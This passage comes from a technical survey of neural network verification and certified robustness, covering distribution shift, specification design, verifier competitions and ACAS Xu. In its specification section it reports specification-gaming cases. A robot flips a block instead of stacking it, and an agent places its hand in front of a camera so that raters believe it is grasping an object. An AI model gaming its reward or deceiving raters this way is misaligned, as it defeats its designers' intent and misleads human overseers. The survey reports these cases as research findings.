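| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

With noise training, weather and lighting changes reduced the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 74% on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the random noise used in training, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel and so does little to prepare a network for changes that vary slowly across a picture, as fog does. They tested this by adding regular wave patterns of a fixed strength to the pictures. The certificates held up well against fine patterns and shrank sharply against broad ones.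 Other robust networks, which had no certificates, kept high accuracy under the weather and lighting changes, so these were not simply too severe for any network.

FourierMix increased the certified radii everywhere, but on ImageNet the radius was still 68% smaller under weather and lighting changes than on clean images. Much of the improvement on ImageNet came from penalising inconsistent answers. An existing penalty of this kind, used without FourierMix's altered images, had already raised the radius to 0.736 on clean images and 0.220 under weather and lighting changes.

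Sun and colleagues conclude that such networks are not ready for real-world use. Their measure doesn't show how dangerous the failures would be, because a low average can come from wrong answers or from right answers with small certificates, a difference that would matter a great deal to an operator. It does show that a certified radius measured on clean test images is a poor guide to the radius in fog. Dvijotham argued in 2021 that formal guarantees matter mainly because a network may work in an environment unlike the one it was trained in. These experiments are a problem for that argument because the guarantee itself shrank when the environment changed. The result applies only to randomised smoothing, whose certificates are probabilistic, and networks trained with interval bounds might behave differently.

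Researchers still test robust networks on corrupted images. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its training method beat other kinds of adversarial training at every strength of corruption on CIFAR-10-C. The paper compares adversarially trained networks only with one another, so it does not show that they handle corruption better than ordinary networks, and the earlier conflict over that comparison remains unresolved.

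### New photographs and video

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested models on unmodified photographs from new sources, rather than on photographs with artificial changes such as computer-generated fog. It covered 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them built or trained specifically for robustness. The test sets included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that Benjamin Recht, who also worked on the 2020 study, and colleagues had collected earlier to reproduce the original ImageNet test set.

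A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that more accurate models usually do better on new pictures too. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to 78 standard models that predicts a model's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the old ones. They call the amount by which a model beats this prediction its effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{accuracy on new pictures}-\beta(\text{accuracy on old pictures}),$$

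where β is the fitted curve. If standard models with 80% accuracy on the old pictures typically get 70% of the new ones right, a robust model that goes from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

Robustness to norm-bounded attacks did not predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (correlation −0.05). For robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation was 0.24. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several kinds of natural change, but it did not help reliably. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

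Adversarially trained models did better on video. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same to a person, but a network may label one correctly and the next wrongly. The researchers scored each model on the worst frame in a short stretch of video, and adversarially trained models beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. This natural change is the one most like a small perturbation, so it is plausible that some of the robustness carries over.

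A model can beat the prediction and still make more mistakes, because adversarial training also reduces ordinary accuracy. On the worst frames, the adversarially trained versions of one common network were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version on the first collection and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. The ordinary version would still have been the better choice for a camera, unless consistency between frames mattered more than accuracy.

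The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model beat the prediction by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Norm-ball robustness can therefore help with a change far outside any perturbation budget. But it doesn't help reliably, and a developer couldn't have told from the model's robustness under attack that it would help with paintings and not with new photographs.

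Taori and colleagues measured robustness with attacks rather than certificates, and the models they tested date from 2020 or earlier. They did not want the study to discourage work on adversarial examples, which they consider a real security problem. Their results are evidence against the claim that progress on small perturbations can substitute for progress on natural change.

### Transfer learning and other side benefits

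Developers often use transfer learning, in which they train a network on a large collection of pictures such as ImageNet and then adapt it to another task with fewer pictures. Normally, networks that are more accurate on the first task also do better on the second. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust networks often did better than standard networks on a common set of other classification tasks, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

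Mangal and colleagues cite this result as one of several side benefits of robustness, along with better recognition of unfamiliar inputs, more interpretable explanations, better generalisation, and more stable training of image-generating networks. They give references but no figures, so their list doesn't show how large or dependable the benefits are.

They also suggest why such benefits might exist. A network that has learned to recognise dogs partly by the tennis balls that often appear beside them may do well on test photographs but call a cat with a tennis ball a dog. They think adversarial examples reveal the same kind of fault, because a pattern that means nothing to people changes the answer. A network without adversarial examples would have to rely more on features that people would recognise as relevant. The results on transfer learning and on paintings fit this account quite well,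 but the digit experiments show its limits. Counting bright pixels is robust to large perturbations, even though it is a poor way to recognise an 8.

Transfer learning is useful, but it provides only indirect evidence about safety, because the developer adapts the network with labelled pictures from the new task. A car that meets unexpected fog has no such pictures to train on. The benefit also does not depend on a certificate, since robust training can improve what a network learns without any proof about the result. Any certificate for the original network no longer applies once further training changes its weights.

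## Specifications beyond small perturbations, and errors in the specification itself

Robust training sometimes helps with changes that no certificate covers, but not reliably enough to replace a guarantee. To guarantee that a network respects the laws of physics, or that an agent acts safely, someone has to state the property and verify it. A robustness certificate pairs a set of inputs (the norm ball) with a condition on the outputs (that the label stays the same). DeepMind's verification group wrote several papers that replaced the output condition with something closer to what users want, but it made much less progress on replacing the norm ball.

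### Physics, related labels and downstream errors

In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) noted that most earlier proofs showed only that a network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. They pointed out that a self-driving car's vision system can safely mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for a car. A requirement that treats all wrong labels alike can't express this difference.

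Their clearest example is a network that predicts how a pendulum moves. It receives the pendulum's horizontal position w, height h and angular velocity ω, and predicts their values a moment later, w′, h′ and ω′. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, with gravitational acceleration g, the energy is

$$E(w,h,\omega)=mgh+\tfrac{1}{2}ml^2\omega^2.$$

Friction can only reduce this energy, so the network should satisfy

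$$E(w',h',\omega')\le E(w,h,\omega).$$

A 1 kg pendulum of length 1 m that is 0.10 m above its lowest point and turning at 1 radian per second has about 1.48 joules of energy. If the network predicts a height of 0.12 m and a velocity of 0.9 radians per second, both numbers look plausible, but together they give 1.58 joules, so the prediction violates conservation of energy.

The verification methods described earlier can't check this directly, because they require a condition on a weighted sum of the outputs, and energy depends on the square of ω′. Qin and colleagues therefore enclosed the square in a simpler region with a straight upper edge. If ω′ is known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, its square can't exceed 2ω′ − 0.99. At ω′ = 1 this limit is 1.01, close to the true value of 1. If ω′ is known only to lie between 0 and 2, the limit at the same point is 2, which is too loose to be much use.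 With this replacement the problem becomes convex, and its solution is an upper limit on the largest possible violation.

Two other requirements concern classifiers. One takes account of how different the labels are in meaning. If the true label of image x is i, d(i, j) is the distance in meaning between labels i and j, and P(j|x) is the probability that the network gives to j, the requirement is

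$$\sum_j d(i,j)\,P(j|x)\le 0.23.$$

The distances come from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The requirement based on them can be more lenient or stricter than ordinary robustness. With made-up distances of 0.1 from truck to car and 0.9 from truck to frog, a network that wrongly classifies a truck as a car with 70% confidence scores 0.07 and passes. One that is 70% sure of truck and 30% sure of frog scores 0.27 and fails, even though its answer is right.

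The last requirement is for an accounting program that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. The expected error in the sum of two digits must be at most 1. This allows errors that cancel out, such as reading a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. The requirement simplifies accounting, where misreading a digit in the thousands column causes an error a thousand times as large as the same mistake in the units column.

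Qin and colleagues measured how close the share of test cases they could prove came to the best possible result. Their benchmark for the pendulum was a brute-force check of 239,000 points. For the classifiers, it was the share of test cases on which an attack found no violation.

| Requirement | Size of input change | Gap between proven share and comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum loses energy | 0.02 | 4 percentage points (70% against 74%) |
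| Pendulum loses energy | 0.06 | 22 points |
| Errors stay close in meaning | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 points |
| Small error in the sum | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 points |
| Small error in the sum | 6/255 | about 13 points |

The method therefore worked well for small input changes, and for the pendulum it was about ten times faster than brute force.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether verifying the energy requirement gives useful information about a network. They trained one network only to predict the next state, and another with an extra penalty for breaking the energy law. The two were about equally accurate on test data, but at a radius of 0.06 the method verified 64% of cases for the network trained with the penalty and 35% for the other. (The 64% doesn't fit the paper's comparison with brute force, which implies at most 52% at that radius.) The researchers then fed each network's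 predictions back into it for 200 steps. The pendulum predicted by the network trained with the penalty followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the one predicted by the other network kept swinging.

This is a real but small success for the argument that average accuracy can hide faults. It involves only one pair of networks, and anyone could have found the fault by running the 200 steps. The requirement is also far from a full description of a pendulum. A useless network that always predicts a motionless pendulum at its lowest point would never break the energy law.

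All three experiments still used norm balls. Qin and colleagues wrote that they would ideally verify a requirement for every "reasonable" input, but they had no definition of a reasonable input to a digit classifier, so they settled for small l-infinity balls around test examples. Their work clearly advances what a verifier can check about outputs, but it adds no protection when a system receives inputs unlike its test data.

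### Typing errors, missing words and random noise

In text, researchers can define the allowed changes without a norm. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) required a classifier to keep the right answer when someone replaces a few words with synonyms or hits a few neighbouring keys by mistake. One network correctly judged "you've seen them a million times" to be negative, but changed its answer when "seen" became "sern".

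The number of variants grows quickly with the number of typing errors allowed, and one test sentence had over 1.4 million variants with up to three errors. A network receives each symbol as a list of numbers, so the verifier has to enclose all these variants in a region. A simple box would include sentences in which every symbol has changed. Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape, built from the sentences with a single change, and then applied interval bounds. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of changes allowed.

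For short film reviews they could also check every variant by brute force, which gives an unusually clear comparison of testing and proof:

| Training method (up to three typing errors) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with every variant checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

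The adversarially trained network was robust on only about a quarter of the reviews, although the attack made it look almost as robust as it was accurate. Training with interval bounds lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points and nearly tripled the share of reviews on which the network was robust. With synonyms, which allow far fewer variants, its advantage over adversarial training was only about two points.

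Typing errors happen without an attacker, so this requirement is closer to everyday use than invisible changes to pixels. But the guarantee depends on the list of substitutions. The synonym database allowed "fails loudly" to become "fails aloud", which does not really mean the same thing. The list also leaves out many other changes, and *CERT-ED* (2024) points out that inserting a single word voids any certificate based on substitutions. Huang and colleagues studied only shallow networks and expected their bounds to loosen as networks get deeper.

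In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020), Welbl, Huang and colleagues worked on the opposite fault, in which a network ignores changes that should matter. Their network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For a fifth of the examples in a standard test set, they could delete at least 78% of the words in the first sentence without lowering the network's confidence. Such a network is probably relying on something other than the sentence's meaning.

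The requirement was that deleting words must never make the network more confident in its original answer:

$$P(\hat y\,|\,x')\le P(\hat y\,|\,x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ obtained by deleting words from } x.$$

Here ŷ is the answer for the full text x. Welbl and colleagues could verify this requirement for only 2.8% of examples with ordinary training and 18.4% with interval-bound training. They deliberately chose a weak requirement because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while deleting "the" may change nothing, which makes it hard to say how confidence should change. Even this requirement has exceptions, since a network could reasonably become more confident when someone deletes "somewhat". They warned that researchers need to be certain that "whatever is specified is desirable". Requiring answers to stay the same when words are deleted would have rewarded the fault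 they were trying to remove.

The group also extended verification to statements about probability, because robots' sensors are noisy and pedestrians' behavior is uncertain. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) showed how to verify statements such as "given this model of how pedestrians behave, the probability of a collision is small". It replaced the fixed Lagrange multipliers of the earlier method with functions, so that the verifier can use information about the noise instead of always assuming the worst case. In a small example, the worst-case assumption gives an upper bound of 1 on a quantity, and the new method gives about 0.37.

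Most of the experiments, none of which involved cars or pedestrians, tested whether a network recognises that a picture is unlike its training data. This would be valuable for a system that has to ask for help. Berrada and colleagues measured how often the network is more confident about a familiar picture than about an unfamiliar one. For their largest network, they raised the guaranteed minimum from 0% to 29.5%. Random guessing scores 50%, so this doesn't establish that the network beats guessing. The guarantee also covered only pixel changes of at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. The best attack reduced the figure only to 67.4%, so the network may have been much better than the proof could show. A small network for handwritten characters had a guaranteed minimum of 65%.

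Berrada and colleagues wrote that their guarantees "crucially depend on having an accurate modeling of the uncertainty", and that an inaccurate model could lead people to overestimate a system's reliability, with catastrophic results. For example, if pedestrians step into the road more often than the uncertainty model assumes, a self-driving car could hit more people than the proof allows, even though the proof is correct for that model.

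### Searching for an agent's failures

DeepMind researchers mostly relied on testing to evaluate agents, which were central to the group's public argument. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict which situations would make an agent fail, then concentrated the tests on those situations. A good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained the predictor on less robust related agents. Their experiments used a simulated humanoid and simulated driving.

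A tester who looks for dangerous situations will see more failures than a user would, but the tester can correct for this. If dangerous situations make up one in 1,000 cases in ordinary use and half of the tests, each failure in such a test counts as 1/500 of a failure in the estimate. The researchers could therefore estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use while spending most of their effort on difficult cases. They found failures in minutes to hours, where random testing would have taken days or might have found nothing.

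Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for environments in which agents perform badly despite doing well on average. In Kohli and colleagues' account of the results, agents that matched people on average at finding a goal in a three-dimensional maze failed completely in some surprisingly simple mazes. The failures persisted after the researchers removed many of the walls. Random sampling almost never produced mazes that caused these failures.

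These mazes were legitimate tasks, and no attacker had altered what the agents saw, so the experiments addressed rare, natural failures much more directly than norm-ball certificates did. But they proved nothing about mazes the search did not reach, whereas DeepMind's image work did provide proofs, though of limited relevance. The predictor may also miss failures that the weaker agents never had, and the estimated failure rate depends on how well the simulator represents real use.

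A proof about an agent would also need a model of its environment, which Seshia and colleagues considered hard to get for a self-driving car. If the model leaves out how a wet road affects braking, the car may break a rule that the verifier proved it would obey. Testing in a simulator avoids some of this difficulty, because a tester only has to run the simulator, whereas a verifier has to reason about all its possible outcomes.

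### A proof of the wrong thing

Showing that a system meets a requirement is difficult, and the requirement itself may be wrong. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Wiblin asked whether people would be able to formally verify the safety of machine-learning systems. Kohli thought a more pertinent question was whether they could specify what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify".

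Kohli gave the example of explaining to someone what a car is. If you say that it has four wheels and moves, the listener may point to a child's scooter that does too. You can correct the mistake because you share ideas about size and about people sitting inside, which a verifier lacks. Kohli said that one can check a network against a concept that can be written as an equation, but he asked how anyone could verify a concept they can't describe analytically.

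The problem is worse for a general agent, which has no fixed range of tasks and so no obvious specification language. Kohli discussed two possibilities: people could build a translator between the machine's concepts and their own, or build a machine that understands human concepts. Either way, someone would have to check that the machine's concept of "safe" matches the human one, and this check would itself need a specification.

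Kohli was fairly optimistic about hard technical problems. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers now have good tools for proving that many programs do. This is a good reason to expect progress in verification, but a weaker reason to expect it in specification, because everyone already agreed on what it means for a program to stop.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which a system satisfied its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking.

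Suppose a team had tried to prove that this robot was ready for use, with blocks 4 cm tall:

1. The team wants the red block to stand on the blue one. In that position its bottom face is 4 cm above the table.
2. The team turns the reward into a requirement. From every starting position in a stated set, the bottom face must end up at least 3 cm above the table, with the arm no longer touching the block.
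3. The robot flips the block. The face that used to be at the bottom is now on top, 4 cm above the table.
4. The verifier computes the lowest height that the face could end up at, allowing for small errors in the robot's camera and movements. If the result is 3.8 cm, the requirement holds and the verifier reports a proof.
5. The red block is on the table in every case that the proof covers, and the blue block has nothing on it.

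The proof is correct, and a more precise verifier would reach the same conclusion. Verifying a larger set of starting positions would only extend the guarantee to more failures. Training the robot to satisfy the requirement in the worst case could even make things worse, because it would tend to favour flipping, which is easier than stacking and so probably goes wrong less often.

Unlike the Lego robot, which met a faulty requirement, the energy-creating pendulum network failed to meet a sensible one, so a verifier could help expose the fault. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents simple test environments built around this distinction. Each has a performance score that the agent can't see. If the agent's reward matches this score, a failure counts as a robustness problem, and otherwise as a specification problem. This works in a small grid because the researchers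 know exactly what they want. If a company had such a score for its household robot, it could give the score to the verifier as the specification.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines a fault that is easy to confuse with a bad objective, in which an agent behaves as if it had learned a substitute goal that leads to similar behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a robot trained to put a red block on a blue one, in rooms where the blue block is always on the left, may learn to put the red block on whatever is on the left. The stated objective can be perfectly good here. A verifier could in principle catch the fault, but only if the set of inputs includes rooms with a different arrangement. A proof that covers only small changes to the training rooms would succeed despite the fault.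 The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its largest shortfall, compared with the best it could have done, over a range of environments. Like the maze tests, this directs attention to the environments where the agent does worst.

### Incomplete requirements and requirements learned from people

Verification can be useful without a complete specification. Proving that a robot arm never presses harder than a certain force would prevent broken fingers, even though that rule doesn't cover stacking. Kohli pointed out that ordinary training data is also an incomplete specification, because it gives the right output for only some inputs. The pendulum and film review examples show that adding a rule about energy or spelling mistakes to the data can remove real faults.

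An incomplete requirement does more harm when it is a robot's whole objective than when it only restricts how the robot does another task. The force limit is a restriction, so the robot gains nothing from finding unusual ways to satisfy it. The Lego requirement was the whole objective, so training searched for any shortcut the designers had failed to rule out. Designers could rule out flipping by requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face. They would then also have to require that the block rest on the blue one, because the robot might put it on something else.

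A false requirement is more dangerous than an incomplete one. The certified MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested had to give the same answer even when a change to the image made people see a different digit, so meeting the requirement forced them to make errors. Adding requirements is therefore safe only if each one is true for every input it covers.

If people can't write down what they want, a system might learn it from their reactions, as Kohli and colleagues suggested in their outlook. People watch what the system does and rate it, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. A verifier can work with this network because, unlike the people, it is a mathematical function. Let r̂(s) be the learned score of an outcome s, and r(s) the score that people would give if they fully understood it. Suppose a verifier proves that r̂(s) is at least c for every outcome that the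 agent can bring about. What follows about the true score is

$$r(s)\ge c-\max_{s'}\big(\hat r(s')-r(s')\big),$$

where s′ ranges over the same outcomes. The last term is the largest amount by which the learned model overrates any of them. If c is 0.9 and the model never overrates an outcome by more than 0.05, people would give every outcome at least 0.85. But if a single outcome deserves 0 and the model gives it 0.95, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.05, which is worthless on a scale that starts at 0.

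Nobody can compute this largest error, because r has no formula. Developers can compare the learned scores with people's ratings on a sample of outcomes, but a small average error on the sample doesn't limit the largest error. The agent's outcomes also aren't a random sample. If the agent was trained on the learned score, training rewarded it for reaching outcomes that the model overrates. A proof about r̂ is still valid, but it concerns a learned model whose accuracy can only be estimated statistically.

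People's ratings can also be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from the ratings of people watching through a camera. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be holding the object. A network that predicted these ratings perfectly would have given this behavior a high score, and a verifier could have proved that the agent always earned that score.

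Learned requirements may still be better than handwritten ones when a task is too vague for a formula. Developers can keep asking for feedback. They can also use the group's testing methods to look for outcomes that the model rates highly, and show those to people before the agent produces them. Each correction would improve the model but require a new proof, since the earlier proof concerned a score no longer in use.

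## Where certification has been achieved and used

Stating a requirement only helps if a verifier can check whether the network meets it. Progress on image classifiers is fairly easy to follow because researchers have reported verified accuracy on the same few data sets and perturbation budgets since 2018.

### Verified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The table starts with Gowal and colleagues' 2018 results from interval bounds, rounded to whole percentages. The later deterministic figures are the highest in two recent comparisons. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines interval bounds with lessons from an adversarially trained "teacher" network and lists rival methods beside its own. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six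 more certified networks. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

Deterministic certificates are strict proofs of robustness, and the ones here cover l-infinity changes. The probabilistic certificates come from randomised smoothing and use other norms, so their percentages are not comparable with the deterministic ones above them.

| Certificate | Pictures and budget | Verified accuracy, 2018 | Later verified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the later network |
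|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | MNIST, 0.1 | 98% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Deterministic | MNIST, 0.3 | 92% | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| Deterministic | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50% | 66.0% | 83.5% |
| Deterministic | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32% | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Deterministic | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 28.4% | 41.9% |
| Probabilistic | ImageNet, l2 of 0.5 | – | 71% | – |
| Probabilistic | CIFAR-10, l1 of 0.5 | – | 85.0% | – |

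MNIST was nearly solved at these budgets from the start. On CIFAR-10 the gain is 16 points at the smaller budget and 8 at the larger one, but some of it owes little to new ideas. The interval method itself reached 56.0% and 35.3% in later runs that Melis and colleagues quote. Their own network certifies 35.8% at 8/255, half a point more. The 40.4% comes from SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its scores can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this kind the undisputed leaders at that budget. SortNet still misclassifies 45% of unaltered pictures.

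Certification also involves giving up some accuracy for a guarantee. At 8/255, the teacher network classified 73.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, about 20 points more than the certified student's 53.7%. Under a standard set of attacks the gap was much smaller, 42.0% against 36.7%. However, the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten pictures it tried within 1,000 seconds each.

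The 71% for full-sized ImageNet pictures comes from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). The allowed change is small. If an attacker spreads it evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, each can change by a third of a brightness step. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to classify many noisy copies of each picture. Mangal and colleagues note that, for this reason, researchers usually test such methods on only 1% of the ImageNet validation pictures.

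The computation needed for certification may be falling. The last figure in the table, from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), is for a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. That figure uses the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, so with a budget of 0.5 an attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or many values by much less each.

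Lipschitz networks avoid the sampling. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how the certificate follows from running the network once. If L limits how fast the scores can change under l2, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is about 0.99. The hard part is training a network that keeps L small and still separates the classes well. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this with networks of one to two billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), while most earlier systems had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, they improved verified accuracy over previous Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an l2 budget of 1. That budget is twice the one in the table, but if spread evenly it still changes each value by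 less than one brightness step.

### The size of the networks

LipNeXt can be so large because its designers built the limit into the network, whereas a general verifier has to work with whatever network it is given. Since 2020 the developers of such verifiers have competed every year in VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or produce an input that violates it. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It computes linear bounds and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into smaller cases.

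The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all of the network's 18 tasks, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel and others every pixel. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16.

Architecture is a problem as well as size. The competition also included two vision transformers, which have the type of architecture behind most current large models. Their developers had cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The developers, who also built α,β-CROWN, had removed the easiest tasks. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

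Computing time limits verification even for networks trained to be certified. When α,β-CROWN checked the six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A wider CIFAR-10 network was more accurate on ordinary images than the standard one (85.4% against 83.5%) but had a lower verified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images for the wider network, so that network may be just as robust as the standard one.

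Verification results were poor for road signs, a favourite example among researchers. The competition's three classifiers of German signs had weights and activations simplified to suit small computers, and two were more than 95% accurate. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 tasks, and no tool proved robustness in any of the other nine. These results would at least show a carmaker that the networks are fragile.

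### False proofs

A sound method can still give a false proof if its implementation has errors, and rounding is one source of them. The mathematics assumes exact numbers, but neural networks usually run on numbers with about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. A network's scores therefore depend slightly on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and a proof with a tiny margin may not hold for the network as it runs in practice.

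In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) deliberately searched for cases where small numerical errors make a verifier's results wrong. They found inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Errors this small would rarely matter for random inputs, but a certificate is meant to hold even against someone searching for exceptions, and Jia and Rinard showed that such a search can succeed.

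Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of ordinary software errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. There were over 1,100 such answers, 955 of them from one unfinished program. This total greatly overstates the number of false proofs, because it includes claims of a violation without a valid example. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer, and the runner-up had none.

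The scoring could also miss false proofs. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the tasks, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid violation. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which they could find an attack, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

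The organisers have responded in several ways:

- Some tasks now have known answers. One set turns logic puzzles into networks, half of them with a solution and half without. Another hides violations that standard attacks have trouble finding, and this is where α,β-CROWN made its mistake.
- A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a right one earns 10.
- Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance when they checked violations, so that one tool could prove a property, another could "violate" it just outside the permitted inputs, and both could count as right. In 2026 only a violation that satisfied the exact conditions could overturn a proof.

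Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the last rule does not remove the rounding problem, because the reference program that checks a violation also rounds. They eventually want to require each tool to write out its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program could check the steps. An operator would then have to trust only that program. Other researchers are working on the arithmetic itself, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

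Checkable proofs may soon matter more because people no longer write all verifiers by hand. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner. In 2019 Kohli and colleagues hoped that AI would help design proofs, and Vibecheck is an early example. A clean record in one competition is encouraging, but like any test, it cannot rule out errors in the verifier.

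### Collision avoidance

A pixel budget of 8/255 has no clear physical meaning on a road, but some networks have only a few inputs, each of them a physical quantity. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, advises when and how to turn. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks as a compact substitute. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

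Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested *Reluplex*, a complete verifier, on these networks. Each ReLU can be on or off, so verifying a network with 300 of them could in principle require 2<sup>300</sup> separate checks. Reluplex first solves the linear equations, then repairs any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. This allowed exact proofs for much larger networks than earlier complete methods could handle.

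One of the ten properties concerns an aircraft almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The box of inputs is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- heading almost exactly opposite to the drone's;
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the other aircraft.

The network must not advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in this box. Proving this is mathematically very similar to certifying robustness, since an l-infinity ball is also a box. But the ball surrounds one test image, while this box contains every encounter that fits the description, including those nobody has recorded. Such a proof addresses rare failures directly, which certificates around test images cannot do.

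The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found violations in the other 47. Some properties concern only how the network ranks its options, so a violation does not necessarily mean a possible collision. The result is still useful because the networks were supposed to reproduce a carefully designed table.

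A requirement stated in physical units is also easier to judge than a pixel budget. At the speeds in the example, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. Dividing distance by speed shows that they will close the horizontal gap in less than a second, too late for any turn to make much difference. The property is a sensible check that the network has not learned nonsense, but meeting it would do little to prevent a collision.

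Safety depends on whether an aircraft that repeatedly follows the advice stays clear of the other one. Bak and Tran (2022) examined this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them, using a simplified model that divides positions and speeds into small cells. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and another aircraft that flies straight on, all of which favour the system. Where the proof failed, they made the cells smaller, until they found collisions that also occurred without the simplification.

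So exact proofs about single pieces of advice had not established that the prototype avoids collisions. The later check tested the requirement that people cared about, and the networks did not meet it. This result supports using verification to find faults before anyone flies the system. The check was feasible because two aircraft in level flight can be described with only a few variables and obey known laws of motion.

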